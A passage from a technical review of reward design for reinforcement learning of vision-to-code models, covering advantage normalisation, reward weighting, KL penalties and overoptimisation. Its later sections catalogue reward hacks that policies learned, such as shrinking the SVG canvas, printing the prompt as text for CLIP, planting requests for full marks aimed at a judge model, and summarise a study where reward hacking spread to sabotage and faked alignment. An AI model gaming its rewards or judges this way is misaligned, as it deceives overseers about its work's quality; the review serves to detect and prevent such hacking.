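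Now suppose the fourth rollout also renders and scores 0.90. All four earn the point for rendering, so that point cancels out. The standard deviation is only 0.028, and the advantages become 0, 1.41, -1.41 and 0. A difference of 0.04 from the mean, which may be only noise in the image encoder, determines the whole update.

Changing the weight of the render-success term has little effect on the failed rollout's own advantage. In a group of four with one outlier, dividing by the standard deviation puts the outlier at about -1.73 whether the gap is large or small. A heavier penalty therefore doesn't discourage crashes more strongly, but it does shrink the differences in advantage among the three rollouts that rendered.

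Here is how several alternatives treat the two groups:

| Method | One rollout fails | All four render |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the standard deviation | 0.58, 0.63, 0.53, -1.73 | 0, 1.41, -1.41, 0 |
| Subtract the mean only | 0.48, 0.52, 0.44, -1.43 | 0, 0.04, -0.04, 0 |
| Normalise each term separately | 1.15, 1.26, 1.05, -3.46 | 0, 1.41, -1.41, 0 |
| The same, but normalise visual scores over rendered outputs only | 0.58, 1.80, -0.65, -1.73 | 0, 1.41, -1.41, 0 |
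| Divide by the standard deviation or 0.1, whichever is larger | 0.58, 0.63, 0.53, -1.73 | 0, 0.40, -0.40, 0 |

Subtracting only the mean, as RLRF does, keeps a tiny difference tiny. But if 0.04 is a real improvement, the policy now learns it very slowly. A failed render still outweighs the differences between pictures, although a smaller render-success term would now reduce that failure's influence.

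The evidence favours this method when the scores are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of a text model's answers when a learned model supplied the rewards. The change made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same amplification in training image generators, where similar pictures get tightly clustered scores. It calls this an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking to it.

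Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, got a less favourable result with a 1.5-billion-parameter text model trained to call software tools. Without the division, the model's correctness improved as much as with ordinary GRPO, but it failed to learn the required format.

Their own method, GDPO, normalises each reward term within the group before adding the terms up:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \bar r_k}{\sigma_k},$$

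where $r_{k,i}$ is rollout $i$'s score on term $k$. It then standardises the sums over the whole batch, so that adding more terms doesn't make the updates larger.

GDPO is meant to preserve differences between groups that ordinary GRPO can erase. If a group has two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, and one rollout fails both tests, GRPO gives advantages of -1 and 1 whether the other rollout passes one test or both. When it passes both, GDPO gives -2 and 2 before the batch step. On competition mathematics, GDPO improved accuracy by up to 6.3 percent over GRPO and kept more answers within a length limit.

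The original GDPO experiments all used text. *Decomposer* (2026) applies GDPO to a model that turns music into programs, and *APE* (2026) uses it with a VLM's scores for several aspects of a generated image.

GDPO doesn't solve either problem in the example. The failed rollout has a visual score of 0, which widens the spread of the visual term just as it did the total. The pictures only become distinguishable if the visual term is normalised over the rendered outputs alone, and then training discourages a picture that scored 0.86 because the others scored slightly higher. When everything renders, GDPO amplifies the 0.04 difference exactly as GRPO does.

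Normalising each term separately is more useful when two informative terms vary by different amounts. If a structural score ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 within a group and a visual score from 0.86 to 0.94, nearly all the variation in their plain sum comes from the structural score. Sun and colleagues ran into this problem when they summed graded scores in *Dr. Seg*. Separate normalisation gives each term the influence its weight suggests, but it also gives a term that is only noise as much influence as an informative one.

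The method in the last row of the table ignores small gaps by setting a minimum value for the standard deviation. A developer can estimate a suitable minimum by scoring several harmless rewrites of the same drawing and measuring how much the scores vary. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes a more elaborate approach, estimating how far a learned reward model's parameters would have to move before a rollout's advantage changed sign. If a tiny change is enough to flip the sign, the rollout is weak evidence in either direction. The estimate takes less computation without the division.

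For vision-to-code, the safest starting point seems to be a small render-success term combined with either mean subtraction or a floor. It handles both groups acceptably, and neither change takes extra computation.

### Choosing the weights

In *OpusAnimation*, Li, Yang and colleagues tested weights directly by varying the balance between the code and video scores from all code to all video. The best ratio was 8 to 2 on all three of their tasks, which start from a detailed description, a short one or a video. Removing the video score made results worse, particularly the share of code that ran. However, the reward and the test scores come from the same judge and the same kind of questions, so the best ratio might differ under another measure.

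Weights have less effect when one goal is much easier than the others. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that a policy often concentrates on the easy goal even when that goal has a low weight. They address this by rewarding the easy goal only after the rollout reaches a threshold on the hard one. For instance, a developer who wants short programs could reward brevity only when the drawing's visual score is above 0.9, so that shorter code can't make up for a bad drawing.

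### Text first, pictures later

The weights can also change during training, and the cost of a judge model is one reason to change them. *Breaking the SFT Plateau* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter VLM to reproduce charts. Its reward is a weighted sum of a textual score $R_{\text{text}}$, a visual score $R_{\text{vis}}$ and an execution score $R_{\text{exec}}$.

$R_{\text{text}}$ compares attributes parsed from the code. The data values count for 40 percent, the chart type for 30 percent, and the layout, titles and labels for 10 percent each. A value is treated as correct if it is within 5 percent of the reference. This reward can therefore detect a bar of the wrong height, which the rules in *MM-ReCoder* miss.

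To read the values reliably, Ma and colleagues train only on charts whose code keeps its data in simple lists or flat dictionaries. That restriction and a chart-type filter cut 130,000 candidates to 45,000, and an image-quality check left 33,000.

$R_{\text{vis}}$ is a similarity score from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, or 0 if the code doesn't render. $R_{\text{exec}}$ is 1 if the code runs and 0 otherwise. The first stage trains on 22,000 charts with weights of 1, 0 and 0.5. The visual weight is 0, so this stage doesn't need Qwen2.5-VL-72B as a judge. In the second stage, all three weights are 0.5. The textual score is based on the code itself, so a program that crashes can presumably still get a textual score.

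Ma and colleagues compared this schedule with simpler ones on ChartMimic:

| Reward and number of charts | Code that runs (%) | Details | Overall resemblance | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 93.2 | 73.0 | 77.6 | |
| Textual, 22,000 | 97.0 | 78.1 | 82.7 | 240 |
| Visual, 22,000 | 97.4 | 79.1 | 84.0 | 1,344 |
| Textual, 22,000, then both, 11,000 | 97.5 | 79.5 | 83.8 | 912 |
| Textual, 22,000, then both, 5,500 | 96.5 | 78.6 | 83.8 | 576 |

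(All runs include the reward for code that executes, at least in the stages with a textual reward.)

The textual reward achieved nearly 80 percent of the largest gain in each quality score, with less than a fifth of the visual reward's GPU time. Adding a short second stage raised overall resemblance by about a point. Ma and colleagues chose the version with 5,500 charts, which more than doubles the GPU time of the textual run. The two-stage runs also saw more charts, but the first stage had already levelled off by 22,000 charts, so the extra data probably doesn't explain the difference.

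It is less certain that the visual reward is better than the textual one. An appendix to the same paper reports that training with the same judge but without textual rewards gave 77.8 for details and 81.9 for overall resemblance, both lower than in the textual run. In *MM-ReCoder*, rules improved details far more than this judge did. But unlike Ma and colleagues' textual reward, those rules cover colour, one of the four things the benchmark's detail score measures.

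The schedule still makes sense whichever reward works better alone. Training removes most of the large, easily parsed errors before the expensive judge is introduced, so the judge's reward can then mainly correct errors the parser misses.

### Where supervised fine-tuning stops helping

Before any reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues ran SFT on six datasets ranging from 200,000 to 2.8 million charts. Performance rose sharply up to 400,000 charts, then slowly up to 1.6 million. Going from 2 million to 2.8 million did not improve it further. Reinforcement learning with the textual reward then added five points using only 22,000 charts.

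Their explanation is that SFT weights every token equally. Plotting code is mostly boilerplate, and only a few tokens contain the data values or colours that determine whether a chart is right. A reward can put 40 percent of its weight on the data, even if the data takes up only a few tokens.

This is good evidence that more data of the same kind would not have helped. It doesn't show that SFT had reached its limit in general, because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the plotting code and each run made a single pass through its data. Li, Yang and colleagues also found that continued SFT made their model worse while GRPO improved it. But their SFT run repeated the same 1,000 examples eight times to match GRPO's eight rollouts per prompt, and a model can easily overfit on so few examples.

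Reinforcement learning is no substitute for SFT, though. Rodriguez and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both tried skipping it, using 7-billion-parameter models:

| Training | SVG: MSE (lower is better) | SVG: DINO | Charts: code that runs (%) | Charts: details | Charts: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.10 | 78.0 | 73.2 | 44.6 | 41.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.23 | 81.1 | 93.8 | 65.6 | 62.3 |
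| SFT only | 8.60 | 93.0 | 93.2 | 73.0 | 77.6 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 4.42 | 96.1 | 97.0 | 78.1 | 82.7 |

(The chart runs use the textual reward. RLRF's main results give an MSE of 4.01 for the full SVG recipe instead of 4.42.)

On charts, reinforcement learning alone taught the model to write working code about as well as SFT did, but the charts were much less accurate. One would expect this from a reward with a render-success term, because code that runs is much easier to find by trial and error than code that draws an accurate chart. On SVG, Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the poor result to a starting model that doesn't know enough of the language to choose suitable shapes.

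Drawing from captions is an exception. Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on captions without any SVG examples, and a judge's rating of how well its drawings matched everyday photo captions rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5. The same method failed with a smaller model. Many more drawings can satisfy a caption than can reproduce a particular image, so a model with basic drawing skills will sometimes produce an acceptable one.

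### Sampling the rollouts

After SFT, the policy needs to produce attempts that differ enough to compare, so RLRF samples at a temperature of 1.1. Sampling divides the network's token scores by this number before turning them into probabilities, so a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely.

In short test runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, results improved as the temperature rose to 1.2, but higher values led to broken output. Long programs are sensitive to this setting. Suppose a program has 500 tokens, each with one correct option and one wrong one, and the model picks the correct option with a probability of 99.9 percent at a temperature of 1. The chance of a program without a mistake is then 61 percent, but it falls to 39 percent at 1.1 and less than 1 percent at 1.5.

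Increasing the number of rollouts per image from 8 to 64 also helped, and Rodriguez and colleagues saw no sign of the benefit levelling off. If one attempt in 20 is good, a group of 8 has a 34 percent chance of containing at least one good attempt, and a group of 64 has a 96 percent chance. But the larger groups required eight times as many drawings for the same number of images. The test doesn't show whether making those extra drawings from more images would have worked as well. Ma and colleagues, Li, Yang and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues all used 8 rollouts.

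Generating the rollouts takes most of the time in RLRF and leaves GPUs idle. The SFT model sometimes repeats drawing commands until it reaches the length limit, and the rest of the batch has to wait. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore limit each batch to the length of its longest reference program plus a small margin. This saves a lot of time early on, but it needs the reference code, which the image rewards don't use.

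### What the KL penalty is worth

Rodriguez and colleagues removed the KL penalty because the reward grew more slowly and levelled off earlier when they used it. They suggest that SVG's strict syntax and a strong reward already confine the policy to a narrow range of outputs, so the penalty mainly limits exploration. Removing it also avoids running the reference model on every rollout.

Faster reward growth doesn't by itself justify dropping the penalty, since a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward would show it too. RLRF's test scores also improved, including on measures it didn't train on, so most of the growth in that run probably reflected real improvement. But without the penalty, training follows the reward alone, so it won't correct a policy that drifts towards unusual images that DreamSim or a judge model scores wrongly. Clipping limits the size of each update, but small updates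 could still add up to a large change over 500 steps.

Dropping the penalty may also weaken some of the model's other abilities. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the policy becomes increasingly specialised in SVG, which may make it worse at following general instructions. A KL penalty would slow this drift but couldn't undo the changes SFT had already made, because it holds the policy close to the SFT model.

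Ma and colleagues also leave the penalty out, while Li, Yang and colleagues keep it at DeepSeek's original weight of 0.04. In *CADENA*, adding it improved the average overlap of the solids. One compromise is to set the weight to zero but still measure the drift on a small sample of rollouts, which takes much less compute than running the reference model on all of them. If the drift suddenly rises, the developer has reason to inspect the drawings.

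## How models exploit these rewards

Rodriguez and colleagues found three ways their SVG policies raised the reward without drawing better pictures. Other teams have reported similar exploits for web pages, object detection and robot control. A few lines of code fix some of them. The others are harder to fix because they come from differences between the score and the quality it is meant to measure, and nearly every score has such differences.

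### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true quality of a policy's outputs and $\tilde J(\pi)$ their average proxy reward. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$\tilde J(\pi) < \tilde J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) > J(\pi').$$

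Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then raise the reward and make the outputs worse. The definition only requires that such a pair exists, whether or not training would ever move from one to the other.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out if together they matter less than any single thing it includes. The rules in *MM-ReCoder* fail this test because they leave out the plotted data, which matters more in a chart than the colour of a label.

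The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but a VLM policy is a probability distribution over outputs, and this makes the definition much harder to satisfy. Suppose there are only three possible charts:

| | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect chart | 1 | 1 |
| Chart with one wrong bar | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Blank page | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A: always the chart with the wrong bar | 0.6 | 0.9 |
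| Policy B: the perfect chart 75% of the time, otherwise a blank page | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The proxy ranks the three charts correctly, but it is hackable because it scores policy A above policy B, while B has the higher true quality. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable. If training can adjust the probabilities freely, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones, which give no training signal, and those that rank all policies exactly as true quality does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, in corrected form, a more hopeful theorem for finite sets of policies. Under mild conditions, such a set always has an informative unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from true quality. But fine-tuning changes probabilities continuously, so this theorem offers little reassurance.

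A definition that counts nearly every reward as hackable can't help a developer choose between rewards. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead start from a proxy that correlates with true quality on a base policy's outputs, and call it hackable if the policy that maximises it has lower true quality than the base policy. The proxy in the table isn't hackable under this definition, because its highest-scoring output is the perfect chart.

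In fine-tuning, the natural base policy is the model before reinforcement learning. By this standard, the extra boxes in *VLM-R1* were reward hacking, because the benchmark score fell below that model's score. The flat DINO curves in *Visual-ERM* don't qualify, because the chart policies still finished better than they started. This standard is lenient, since a policy could exploit a flaw in the reward for half of a run and not count as reward hacking, as long as it had improved enough beforehand.

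### How true quality rises and then falls

Neither definition covers how far one can safely optimise an imperfect reward. The standard measurements come from text models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels. They then trained the policy on a proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

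The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, an effect known as *over-optimisation*. They measured how far the policy had moved by $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. (The formula breaks down very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.) To find the peak, we set the derivative to zero:

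$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

Substituting this back gives a peak height of $R(d^*) = \beta d^*$. The gold score returns to its starting value when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, which is at $e \cdot d^*$, or about 2.7 times the distance to the peak. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the curve looks like this:

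| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | 0 |

The curve is flat near the peak, so stopping somewhat early makes little difference. Increasing the KL divergence from 4 to 7.4 gains only 0.05.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the curve is $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$. It peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain, so a safe limit for one method doesn't apply to the other.

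A larger proxy model mainly lowered $\beta$, and the formula is very sensitive to $\beta$. Reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. The size of the policy mattered much less, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that point. If the same is true of rendered images, Rodriguez and colleagues lost little by dropping the penalty, provided they stopped training in time.

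Gao and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why a proxy misleads. One is random noise. If the proxy is true quality $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, then each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true quality. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. This fraction is never negative, so noise of this kind makes training less efficient but can't make the gold score fall. They attribute most of the fall to the second reason, which is that the policy moves towards outputs unlike those the proxy learned from, where high scores no longer indicate quality. A slightly noisy image encoder is therefore less dangerous than one with a consistent blind spot.

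Later work broadly supports the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and that correcting for response length did not prevent over-optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true quality under best-of-$n$ and similar sampling methods has at most one turning point, so if it rises and then starts to fall, further selection won't restore it.

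Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of training data for the proxy. In their model, the achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. The reason is that $M$ comparisons can give information about at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $n$ normally distributed values is only about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range in their experiments, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40 percent. More labels therefore help slowly, and $K$ should grow only with the logarithm of the data. The formula fitted their measurements well, although plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. They tested best-of-$n$ and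 a reweighting of existing samples, without training a policy.

All of these experiments used text and a learned reward model. Nobody seems to have measured such a curve for rewards based on rendered images. Judge models and image encoders would probably produce something similar, because they are learned too. But true reward may not fall gradually. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments on other reinforcement learning tasks in which it suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Gao and colleagues, who thought their own models could not actively manipulate the proxy, also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

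### The policy controls part of the measurement

An SVG file's `viewBox` sets the range of coordinates that the drawing covers. RLRF's original reward code used it to choose the size of the rendered image, then resized the input image to match. The policy learned to set a 1-by-1 `viewBox`, which shrank both images until there was almost nothing left to compare and made the reward artificially high.

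On a one-pixel canvas, the pixel reward can give every drawing the maximum score of 1. This happens if the code normalises each colour channel separately and adds the usual tiny constant to the standard deviation. A single pixel has no variation, so both images become zeros and their average squared difference is 0. The effect is weaker on larger canvases but doesn't disappear. Shrinking a picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 4 by 4 merges 16,384 pixels into each one, which hides nearly every mistake in the drawing.

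Rodriguez and colleagues fixed this by always rendering at the size and aspect ratio of the input image. *VinciCoder* avoids the problem similarly, by resizing the policy's image to match the target. A tiny canvas then becomes a blurry enlargement, which should score badly against a sharp target.

A policy that writes web pages can control how a page changes after it loads, as well as the page's size. *ReLook* (2025) trains a model to write web pages, using a judge that scores three screenshots together, for example one after loading and two more at one-second intervals. If any screenshot is invalid, the reward is 0. The developers added this rule because the judge might otherwise give high scores to malformed code that looks plausible. The rule makes rewards sparse early in training, so every prompt also includes an instruction to write code that a browser can display.

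*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest-scoring screenshot of each page for its visual comparison, to avoid judging a page by a start-up or failure screen. This is fairer to pages that work properly, but it could also reward a page that looks good briefly and then breaks. A separate judge that operates the page would probably catch many such cases.

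The same weakness exists outside vision-to-code. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, and the reward model wrongly rewarded it. When the policy's output determines the resolution, viewpoint or timing of the measurement, training can raise the score without improving the output. The reward code should therefore fix these settings itself.

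### The metric misses something that matters

Fixing the measurement doesn't help if the score leaves out part of the task. In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, a VLM judged how well each interactive web page worked when operated in a browser, but it was insensitive to some aspects of appearance. The policy raised its interaction score by simplifying the visual structure or omitting features, and the pages became uglier as the reward increased.

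The fix was to add a second comparison, against a reference page that a capable model writes for each request before training. During training, another judge compares screenshots of the two pages and scores how much worse the policy's page is in layout, visual hierarchy and completeness, from 0 to 100. The score is one-sided, so the policy loses reward for a worse page but gains nothing by copying the reference exactly. This suits open-ended requests, which many different pages could satisfy. However, the comparison can't distinguish a page that is as good as the reference from one that is better, so it can't reward improvement beyond the reference.

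A judge can also consistently reward unfinished tasks, and these errors don't average out over training. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a VLM to judge a simulated robot, giving a reward of 1 when the VLM classified the task as successful. In a nut-assembly task, the VLM often reported success too early. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

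Accuracy rewards also miss some errors. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that answered a question about a chart correctly but invented the visual evidence for its answer. The reward checked only the answer, so it did not penalize the invented evidence. This case illustrates the concern in *Vision-SR1* that a right answer doesn't prove the model read the image. An overlap or structural reward for the evidence would reduce the problem, as long as it checks the parts of the image that the answer depends on.

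A weak reward is easy to mistake for a hacked one. In *UI2Code^N* (2025), training on CLIP similarity after SFT made a model worse at writing web interfaces on both benchmarks. The developers attribute this to CLIP capturing only the general meaning of an image. That would make CLIP similarity a weak reward, but it doesn't show that the model exploited it.

The same project checked whether its policy had learned to match screenshots by giving every element fixed coordinates. This produces the right picture, but the page breaks when the window changes size, which an image comparison at a single window size can't detect. The developers measured how often the code used absolute positioning and found that the rate stayed low after reinforcement learning. Their reward ranked several candidate pages against one another, so the result may not hold for other rewards, but it shows that a policy won't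 necessarily exploit every flaw in its reward. SFT may have helped, because reinforcement learning has few chances to reinforce a kind of code that the policy rarely writes.

### A side term with a bad optimum

Rewards often include a small term for something other than quality, such as short code. RLRF uses

$$R_{\text{len}} = 1 - \left(\frac{\max(0,\ L_{\text{pred}} - L_{\text{gt}}/2)}{L_{\text{gt}}}\right)^2,$$

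clipped to between -1 and 1, where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the length of the policy's program in tokens and $L_{\text{gt}}$ is the length of the reference program.

| Length relative to the reference | Length reward |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | -1 |

In some runs, programs kept getting shorter until the policy collapsed and its output was unusable. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the reward as peaking at exactly half the reference length, but the formula also gives the maximum reward to any shorter program, including an almost empty one.

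If a program is as long as the reference, halving its length raises the length term by 0.25. The pixel reward is $2r - 1$ for a correlation of $r$, so it falls by 0.25 when the correlation drops by 0.125. If these are the only two terms and have equal weight, deleting half of the code increases the total reward whenever it lowers the correlation by less than 0.125. Removing the fine details of a drawing could easily meet that condition.

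Below half the reference length, the formula neither rewards nor penalizes further shortening, so something else must have kept the programs shrinking. One possible cause is that the pixel reward can score a blank canvas above a misplaced thin line, so deleting lines could increase the reward on images that the policy can't yet draw well.

Rodriguez and colleagues first tried giving a reward of -1 to any program shorter than half the reference length. This removes the reward for empty programs but puts the best length right next to lengths that get the worst reward. Sampled programs vary in length, so a policy that aims for the best length will often produce a program that is too short and receives -1. Lowering the weight of the length term to 0.1 early in training and raising it gradually proved more stable, perhaps for this reason. At a weight of 0.1, halving the program adds only 0.025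 to the reward, enough to offset a drop of 0.0125 in correlation.

*GACO-CAD* uses the same kind of schedule for CAD programs. But a schedule leaves the bad optimum in place and relies on the policy drawing well enough by the time the length reward's weight rises. Making that reward conditional on accuracy, as *GDPO* does, would remove the bad optimum.

### Words in the picture

When the task is to draw from a caption, the reward depends on how well the picture matches the caption. RLRF's policy learned to raise the similarity score by using SVG's `<text>` element to print the whole prompt on the canvas. This worked because CLIP can recognise writing in images, so a picture containing the prompt has features close to those of the prompt itself.

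Rodriguez and colleagues removed `<text>` elements and similar code before rendering and added a judge model to the reward. (One appendix describes the judge as a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, while another gives 7 billion.) Removing the elements blocks the easiest way to put text in an image, but a model can still draw letters as ordinary SVG curves. The filter also removes writing that belongs in the picture, such as the word on a stop sign.

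Adding a judge doesn't solve the problem by itself, because VLMs read text in images too. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) had already reported this problem with image generators. The policy was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. LLaVA, an early open VLM, described each picture, and the reward measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description contained. When the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something resembling the number instead of drawing the right count. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

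Black and colleagues' generator had no command for drawing text and wasn't trained to write, but it produced misspelled words such as "sixx" from pixels because they were enough to mislead the judge, LLaVA. Newer judges are probably harder to fool with misspellings, but they also read better, which could make correctly spelled text more effective. A judge that answers a separate question about the number of animals would be safer if it were instructed to ignore writing in the image, though nobody has shown that such an instruction still works when a generator is trained against the judge.

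Reproducing an image is less vulnerable to this attack because the reward compares the output with a target picture, and unwanted words make the two differ. But if a VLM makes the comparison, the output could still include a request for full marks. A judge that also receives the source code, as in *ReLook*, could read such a request in a comment that never appears on the page. None of the vision-to-code projects discussed here reports a policy that learned to do this. Two simple precautions are to remove comments before judging and to penalise any text that is absent from the reference, which an F1 score over text labels already does.

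### Whether hacking spreads to other behaviour

The exploits described so far damaged only the task the policy was trained on. A model that learns to cheat on one task may also behave worse elsewhere, which would be more serious. The main evidence for this comes from programming. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat, either in training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training.

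The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to the tasks it cheated on. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' goals, and tried to sabotage code when working as a programming agent. Ordinary safety training with chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

Preventing the cheating stopped the spread to other bad behaviour, and so did more varied safety training. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the other bad behaviour largely disappeared. This suggests that the spread depends on how the prompts present cheating, and not just on the reward for it.

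The experiment shows that hacking can spread, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary training, because the model had been told about the cheats beforehand and was given tasks where they worked. Passing a programming test without solving the problem is also much more clearly cheating than drawing a simpler web page because the judge doesn't notice the difference. In the web page case, the model may have no sign that anything is wrong. If visual hacking does spread, it will probably start with blatant hacks, such as printing the prompt on the canvas or writing instructions to the judge.

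No study of visual or structural rewards appears to have tested whether a model that learns to exploit them also becomes less honest on other tasks. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* examines which tasks, reward designs, algorithms and model sizes make hacking more or less common. *Visual-ERM* checked that its policy could still answer questions about charts and documents, but a model can keep its abilities while becoming less honest. RLRF's canvas bug could be used to test this by training two copies of the same model, one with the bug and one with the fix, and comparing how they behave on tasks that involve no drawing.

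## Testing the reward and judging the trained model

RLRF's developers found the 1-by-1 canvas exploit only after a policy had learned it. A developer can catch many such flaws before training by using the reward to score a few hundred deliberately chosen outputs.

Suppose a developer wants a 7-billion-parameter VLM to reproduce bar charts as Matplotlib code. One of the charts shows the sales of two products over four quarters, with eight bars and a legend. The planned reward is the average of an encoder similarity and a structural score for chart type, text, colour and layout, or 0 if the code doesn't run. (All numbers for this task are invented for illustration.)

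### A ladder of known damage

The developer damages the reference code in several ways. People who will use the charts should then rank the results from least to most harmful and write down the ranking before anyone computes a score. The last two columns show a data score and the reward after adding it.

| Version of the chart | Encoder | Structure | Planned reward | Data | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
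| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Harmless rewrite in Seaborn | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| A bar of 52 changed to 57 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.875 | 0.955 |
| Two bars swapped | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.990 | 0.750 | 0.910 |
| Legend missing | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.915 | 1.000 | 0.943 |
| Pie chart instead of bars | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.690 | 0.000 | 0.460 |

The planned reward fails because it ranks both charts with wrong data above the harmless rewrite. Averaging a data score with the other two scores puts both charts below the rewrite. The data score is the share of reference bars that the program draws in the right place and within 5 percent of the right height.

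One pair is still out of order, since the missing legend lowers the score less than the swapped bars do. The developer could give text more weight, or decide that the original ranking was wrong because swapped bars show false figures. The ladder also shows the limit of the tolerance, since a bar of 53 instead of 52 would not lower the data score.

A single chart proves little, so the developer repeats the test on 50 charts and counts how often the reward ranks each pair of neighbouring versions correctly. Varying the size of the damage also helps, because a reward may detect a bar at twice its correct height but miss one that is 10 percent too tall, which is closer to the errors a policy makes late in training.

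### Degenerate outputs and noise

Some outputs should score badly however they are measured. The developer compares them with a weak but honest attempt, here one that scores better than only a tenth of the SFT model's working programs:

| Output | Encoder | Structure | Data | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank canvas | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Program that opens the input file and displays it | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
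| Weak honest attempt | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| The same average-looking bar chart for every input | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

A blank canvas can score higher than a misplaced thin line under a pixel reward, but it is harmless here. Code that displays the input file gets a perfect encoder score, so a reward based on images alone would teach the policy to copy. The safest fix is to run the code where it can't read the file. The renderer should also reject SVG code that embeds a whole photograph as text.

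The average-looking chart scores low, but GRPO only compares rollouts for the same input, and on a difficult chart this output scores higher than a genuine attempt. The policy could learn to produce average-looking charts for difficult inputs.

Next, the developer renders the same program twice and scores both images. Any difference between the scores is measurement noise, caused for example by a font that loads late or a program that places points at random. A judge model adds more noise if it samples its replies, as Tang and colleagues' judge did at a temperature of 0.3.

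Suppose repeated scores of one image have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the true scores of two rollouts differ by 0.02. If the noise is normally distributed, the better rollout gets the higher score 76 percent of the time. Averaging four scores for each image raises this to 92 percent but requires four times as much scoring.

### What to watch during training

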